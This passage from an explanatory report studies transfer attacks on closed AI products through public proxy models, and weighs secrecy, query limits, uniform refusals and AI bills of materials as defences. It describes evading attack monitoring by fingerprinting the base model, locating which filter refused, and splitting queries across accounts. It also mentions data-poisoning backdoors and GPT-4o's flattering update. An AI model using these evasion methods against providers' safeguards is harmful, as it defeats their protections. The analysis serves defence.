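Sitawarin and colleagues tested PubDef against public models left out of its training, but these models all existed at the time, and most belonged to groups that the training covered. The tests that left a whole group out of training are a better guide to what a new kind of public model could do. Leaving out the corruption group lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack by nearly 32 points.

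A provider has to test its closed model against attacks built with each important new release, and retrain if the model does poorly. Preparing the new attack images takes relatively little effort, but between the release and the retraining the provider does not know how well its defence works. If the provider published an updated version of its own model, that version would be a particularly close proxy, as happened with Magika.

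### From image classifiers to larger models

PubDef's published results cover only image classifiers and alterations that limit how much each pixel can change. The nearest test on a multimodal model uses conventional adversarial training. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tested LLaVA, an open-weight model that answers questions about pictures, with the ordinary CLIP encoder and with three versions of it that other teams had fine-tuned for robustness.

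Images prepared using ordinary CLIP misled the versions with robust encoders at most 0.6% of the time. Images prepared using one robust encoder misled versions with a different robust encoder 6.0% to 11.8% of the time, not far below the 12.8% to 13.8% possible with full access. Robust training thus made the public base model nearly useless as a proxy for its descendants, at least for this basic attack, but the descendants remained good proxies for one another. Every version used the same language model, so a fully closed product might be harder to mislead.

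Training against several stand-ins has also spread beyond classification. *RAPID* (2026) protects text-to-image services from outsiders who train a copy on the service's pictures. The provider trains its generator to produce pictures that disrupt such copying, without knowing which model the copier will use. Protection learned against one stand-in worked poorly when the copier's model came from a distant family, but training against several stand-ins broadened the protection.

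Applying PubDef to a chatbot would raise problems that did not arise in these experiments with image classifiers. A chatbot performs many tasks instead of choosing from a fixed list of answers, and it may have vastly more public counterparts, so the defender would first have to find out which groups of them matter. An attacker can also rewrite a whole passage of text, so the defender would have to limit the alterations used in training differently than for images.

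## Keeping the pipeline secret, and the demand to disclose it

A provider can make an outsider's work harder by saying less about what its product contains, which is much cheaper than retraining a closed model after every important public release. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue recommends this under *Limit Public Release of Information*. The entry covers technical details and facts about an organisation, such as its researchers' names, from which an outsider could infer those details.

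In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives recommended the opposite, an AI bill of materials that would name the models inside a product. The two recommendations conflict most directly over the name of the base model, which is useful to buyers and attackers for much the same reason.

### Why buyers and governments want a list

The AI bill of materials is one of the committees' 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that others would set a standard for where models come from and bar Chinese models from federal contract work. An agency can't enforce such a ban without knowing which models its contractors use. The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace, and argues that the models are harder to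 trace.

Software companies already use bills of materials, which list the components in a product. When someone finds a flaw in a common component, customers check the list to see which of their products contain it. CSO Online's *CISA’s AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its G7 partners extended the idea to AI in May 2026. Their voluntary minimum list covers models, datasets, software, providers and licences.

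Flaws in a base model can spread in the same way. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, point out that a few poisoned documents in the training data are often enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. If researchers find a backdoor in a public model, buyers of every product built on that model need to know. Buyers also need the base model's name to judge the risk from proxies. Without it, a bank whose check reader is a public model can't know that outsiders have an exact copy.

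### What each fact is worth to an attacker

A provider can keep several facts about its pipeline secret, and they differ in how much they would help an attacker and how easily they leak.

| Fact | What an outsider gains | How it gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A proxy that started from the same weights | An identifier in network traffic, as with Composer 2; the tokenizer; agreement with public models on test prompts |
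| Image encoder | A closer proxy: 82% success on the apparently exact encoder in the shopping-agent probe, 39–52% on other encoders | Technical reports; trial and error with public encoders |
| Order of the stages | An attack that allows for the early steps: 16 successes in 20 on checks, compared with 1 for an attack that ignored them | Engineering blogs and job advertisements; queries that reveal how the product resizes or crops |
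| Scores | Training data for a copy, or equations for the last layer | Email headers; log-probabilities |
| Which stage refused | The stage to work on next | Different wording, error codes or response times |

Scores are the easiest of these to withhold, because the provider only has to change what the product returns. The base model's identity is the hardest to keep secret. Its name is short enough to leak in a single line of network traffic, and switching to another model to make the leaked name outdated can take months.

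Knowing the encoder matters less than the table suggests, since attackers can prepare a picture on several public encoders at once.

### An example with ten possible base models

Suppose an outsider knows that a product's base is one of ten public models, each equally likely. An adversarial input prepared on the right model works 60% of the time, and one prepared on a wrong model works 10% of the time. These numbers are invented. A single attempt on a randomly chosen model succeeds with probability

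0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15

or 15%. Keeping the base secret has made the first attempt four times less likely to succeed.

An outsider who prepares one input on each of the ten models and tries them all fails only if the right proxy fails and all nine wrong ones do too. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.4 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.845

or 84.5%. An outsider who knows the base and makes two independent attempts with it succeeds 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²). Secrecy has therefore turned a job of two attempts into a job of ten, which is a small obstacle if attempts are free.

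The obstacle grows if the provider might notice a failed attempt and block the outsider for good. In the next table, every failure carries some chance of this. Each of the two outsiders makes up to ten attempts and stops after succeeding.

| Chance that a failure leads to a block | Success, base secret | Success, base known |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.5% | Almost 100% |
| 20% | 47% | 88% |
| 50% | 26% | 75% |
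| 100% | 15% | 60% |

Secrecy makes a difference of about 15 percentage points in the first row and about 49 in the third. It helps a bank that investigates every suspicious check much more than it helps a website where anyone can keep uploading pictures.

Assuming that the attempts are independent favors the attacker. Some inputs may be hard to alter on any proxy, so the ten attempts tend to fail together. In the extreme case, where a wrong proxy works only when the right one does, trying all ten succeeds 60% of the time, which still matches a single attempt by someone who knows the base.

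The example also leaves out a way to avoid failed attempts. The outsider could first identify the base model with harmless questions, using a test like the one Nikolić and colleagues built, and then make the first real attempt with the right proxy. A provider that watches only for attacks would not notice these questions. Even a partial clue helps, since a single attempt would succeed 27% of the time if the tokenizer narrowed the ten candidates to three.

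### Query limits

A limit on queries is most effective against attacks that learn from the target's answers. At 100 queries a day, the attack on commercial check software would take about 104 days, but the 800 queries that Papernot and colleagues used to copy a simple digit classifier would take only eight days. Someone with a good ready-made proxy may need only one query, which no practical limit can prevent.

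Limits on each account also work only if the outsider has few accounts. With eight accounts, the 800 queries fit into a single day. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, federal investigators found that Chinese AI developers had used fraudulent accounts and networks of relay servers to collect outputs from American models. A provider therefore has to look for similar activity across accounts as well as count the queries from each.

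### Coarser outputs

If a product returns less detail, an outsider needs more queries. After OpenAI and Google restricted the combination of logit bias and log-probabilities, recovering each score took about 15 times as many queries. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, collecting enough scores to recover the last layer would take about 1.5 billion queries instead of about 100 million. At that scale, even a loose query limit becomes a real barrier, so returning less detail and limiting queries work better together.

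Coarse answers don't stop an outsider from training a copy of a closed model, since Papernot and colleagues trained one using only labels. Such answers also give buyers less independent evidence of how closely a public model matches a closed one, because measurements like those of Chlenski and colleagues require log-probabilities.

### Refusals that look alike

Many providers use smaller models to block harmful requests to the main model or harmful answers from it, as Collado and Stangl mention in their list of common defences. If the filters' refusals are worded differently from the main model's, an outsider can tell which stage to target.

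Suppose an input has to pass three stages, and for each stage the outsider has ten possible changes, one of which works. If the product shows which stage refused, the outsider can solve the stages one at a time in at most 30 attempts. If every refusal looks the same, the outsider may have to try all 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations. This assumes that a change made for one stage doesn't affect the others, which will often be false. For the same reason, some login pages show the same message for a wrong user name and a wrong password.

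To hide which component refused a request, a provider has to match the timing of refusals as well as their wording. A filter that reads the request can refuse before the main model starts, so a very quick refusal identifies the filter unless the provider delays it. Hiding the component also prevents honest customers from telling what to change in a rejected request, though the provider can still record the component internally for support staff and auditors.

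### Testing against public proxies

Limits and uniform refusals slow an attacker down, but they don't show the provider whether an attack would work. To find out, the provider has to prepare inputs on public models and try them on its own product before release.

A model can be accurate on ordinary inputs and still have the problem, as the undefended classifiers in the PubDef experiments did. The provider has an advantage over outsiders because it knows the base model and can start with the most dangerous proxy.

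The test has to run a capable attack against the whole pipeline. A provider that had tried only the plain attack on the check-reading system might have concluded that the cropping step protected it.

Even if none of 300 prepared inputs works, the true success rate could be about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an outsider with 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A test with no successes is therefore much more reassuring if the product also limits attempts.

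### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher must remain secure even if the enemy obtains the system. Cryptographers have since made it a basic rule to assume that the attacker knows the design and to rely only on a secret key. A key is shorter than a design, fewer people have to know it, and it is easier to replace after a leak.

Under Kerckhoffs's rule, a secret base model counts as part of the design, because the developers, the hosting company and perhaps some customers know its name, and the provider can't change it overnight. The product should therefore be safe even after the name gets out.

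A closed model's weights make a poor key, even though they look more like one. In the example with 100 weights, a proxy with three-quarters of the signs right was enough to flip the answer, whereas an encryption key that is three-quarters right decrypts nothing. The weights also influence every output, so using the product reveals some information about them. Google's private version of Magika comes closer to what Kerckhoffs recommended, because its method is public and its protection depends on a short key.

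Those who favour secrecy can reply that the rule concerns what designers should rely on and doesn't oblige them to publish anything. In the example with ten base models, secrecy cut the success rate of a single attempt from 60% to 15%, with almost no effort from the provider. The reply is fair, and it is consistent with Kerckhoffs's advice as long as the provider does not treat the secret as its main defence. A provider can keep the base model's name private and still test the product as if every outsider knew it.

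Supporters of openness often go further and argue that publication makes a system safer, because many reviewers find and fix its flaws. Zingg and colleagues doubt that this carries over from software to language models. Reviewers can't read weights the way they read source code, and the training data is too large to inspect thoroughly. Flaws are even harder to fix than to find. A programmer can usually repair a faulty line of code, but the inexpensive ways of changing a language model's behaviour after training are not robust, and a reliable repair may mean training it again. The defender may need months to fix a published weakness that an attacker can use immediately.

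### What licences already require

Some providers can't keep their base model secret because its licence requires them to name it. Meta's licences for its recent Llama models require anyone who offers a product containing one to display "Built with Llama" prominently, for example on a website or in the product's documentation. Anyone who trains a new model from Llama and makes it available must also start its name with "Llama".

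Kimi K2.5's licence has a narrower rule. A product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must show the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently in its interface. Whether this applied to Composer 2 depended on Cursor's revenue and any separate agreement with Moonshot.

Many of Alibaba's Qwen models use the Apache 2.0 licence, which requires notices only from those who distribute copies of the model. A company that runs Qwen on its own servers and sends customers only the answers distributes no copies, so the licence doesn't require it to disclose that it uses Qwen. Disclosure requirements may become less uniform. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that some new Chinese licences make large commercial users negotiate their own agreements, which could differ on whether the user must name the model.

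These terms exist to give developers credit and protect their business, so they require disclosure without regard to its effect on security. A small company that uses Kimi K2.5 unchanged does not have to name it, even though an outsider who guessed the model would have an exact proxy.

### Telling regulators and customers only

Disclosure can be limited to particular readers. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation and give it on request to the EU's AI Office or national authorities, which must protect any trade secrets in it. Developers must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do. The public gets only a summary of the training content. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the duties towards authorities and downstream companies, unless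 they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

A company that retrains someone else's model may fall under these duties itself. In July 2025, the European Commission issued guidelines that set the threshold at roughly a third of the computing power used to train the original model, so companies that adapt a model only lightly would stay below it. If Natural 20's account of Composer 2's training is right, Cursor far exceeded the threshold and would have to document its own changes if it offered the model in the EU.

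The Act's technical file for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must also describe how the provider used or modified other companies' pre-trained models. This is close to an AI bill of materials, except that the file is for authorities. These rules are due to apply later than those for general-purpose models.

US government contracts could serve a similar purpose. In September 2026, the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, issued a new contract clause for language-model systems. The clause ties the oversight of subcontractors to the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, according to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026). That framework emphasises knowing a system's components, dependencies and outside suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's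 *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). An agency could use such a contract to learn which models a product contains without publishing the list.

The Trump administration has discussed making companies post their use of Chinese models on their websites, according to three people cited in Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The purpose would be to discourage that use without restricting it, and it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. Airbnb, one of the companies the plan would cover, told Reuters that its AI work "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" and that it uses only a few Chinese ones, through approved US providers.

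That plan would be poorly targeted as a defence against proxies. It would tell attackers which products rely on a Chinese base and leave buyers uninformed about products with an American one, although a downloadable American model is just as good a proxy. An attacker would learn more from an exact version number, which could identify the base model, than from "Qwen", which names a large family and only narrows the search.

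Confidential disclosure can also fail, because secrets shared with many people tend to get out. If each customer independently has a 1% chance of leaking the list in a given year, a provider with 100 customers has a 63% chance of at least one leak that year. An attacker might also become a customer. The arrangement suits specialised products with a few large buyers, such as check-reading software for banks, better than tools with millions of users.

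Buyers also have to trust the list. Zingg and colleagues explain that users of a closed model can check only its outward behaviour, for example by fingerprinting its answers to detect that the provider has swapped the model. Such tests may be inconclusive for a heavily retrained product like Composer 2. An auditor with access to the product's weights could compare them directly with those of the named base.

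A buyer has good reason to ask which base model a system uses, which version it is, and what tests against public proxies found. The exact order of the stages, the thresholds and the details of the filters help an attacker more than they help most buyers, who mainly need to know whether an independent check could catch a wrong answer before it leads to an action. A provider could give customers the first group of facts and disclose the second only to an auditor.

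### Open weights and other companies' products

A developer that releases a public model may be putting other companies' customers at risk if the model can serve as a proxy for those companies' closed products. Collado and Stangl note this argument without endorsing it, and add that keeping weights closed for this reason would invert Kerckhoffs's principle.

Most of the wider dispute over open weights is about a different danger, misuse of the released model itself. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes both sides. Open weights spread power more widely and allow research that closed models don't, including independent safety studies of DeepSeek R1. But users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can monitor how they use the model or take it back. When OpenAI found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering,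 it restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

Developers cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and this matters for proxies too. If a developer withdrew a model after learning that attackers had used it as a proxy against a bank's software, the attackers would still have their copies. Only the bank or its supplier could reduce the risk, by replacing the component or adding a check.

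This suggests one reply to the argument for restricting access to model weights. A company that builds a product on public weights chooses to do so, usually because they are cheap and capable. It knows which model it used, can test for the resulting weakness and can pay for a defence with the money it saved. Holding the original developer responsible would shift the cost to the party that knows least about the product. The case for disclosure is stronger here than the case for secrecy, because the bank that bought the software did not choose the model inside it.

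The reply fails for products that merely resemble a public model, because their developers bear a risk that other developers' releases helped create. Image attacks developed on public encoders have succeeded against closed models from Google and Anthropic, and nobody outside those companies knows whether their own encoders are derived from any of the public ones.

However, withholding one more encoder would hardly reduce that risk. Under the formula that Liu and colleagues fitted to their results, going from 64 proxies to 65 adds only about one forty-fifth as much as doubling the number would. The formula treats proxies as roughly interchangeable, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a release that is unusually close to a product. Withholding such a model could make a real difference, but its developer usually can't tell how close it is, because the company behind the product keeps its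 own model secret.

Attackers without access to public weights could also train their own proxies, as Pearce and Landers did, though this takes more resources. Restricting access to weights would stop the attackers who can download a model but can't train one, the same group that PubDef defends against.

Defenders would also lose something, because PubDef and pre-release tests both depend on public models to prepare attacks. A large company could train substitutes, but a small one probably could not. Zingg and colleagues accept that openness helps defenders find weaknesses, but argue that the lack of cheap and robust repairs currently limits the benefit. They conclude that no single level of openness is best for every user, and that developers and users should weigh the release of weights, data and training methods separately. They expect the balance to change if better repair methods appear.
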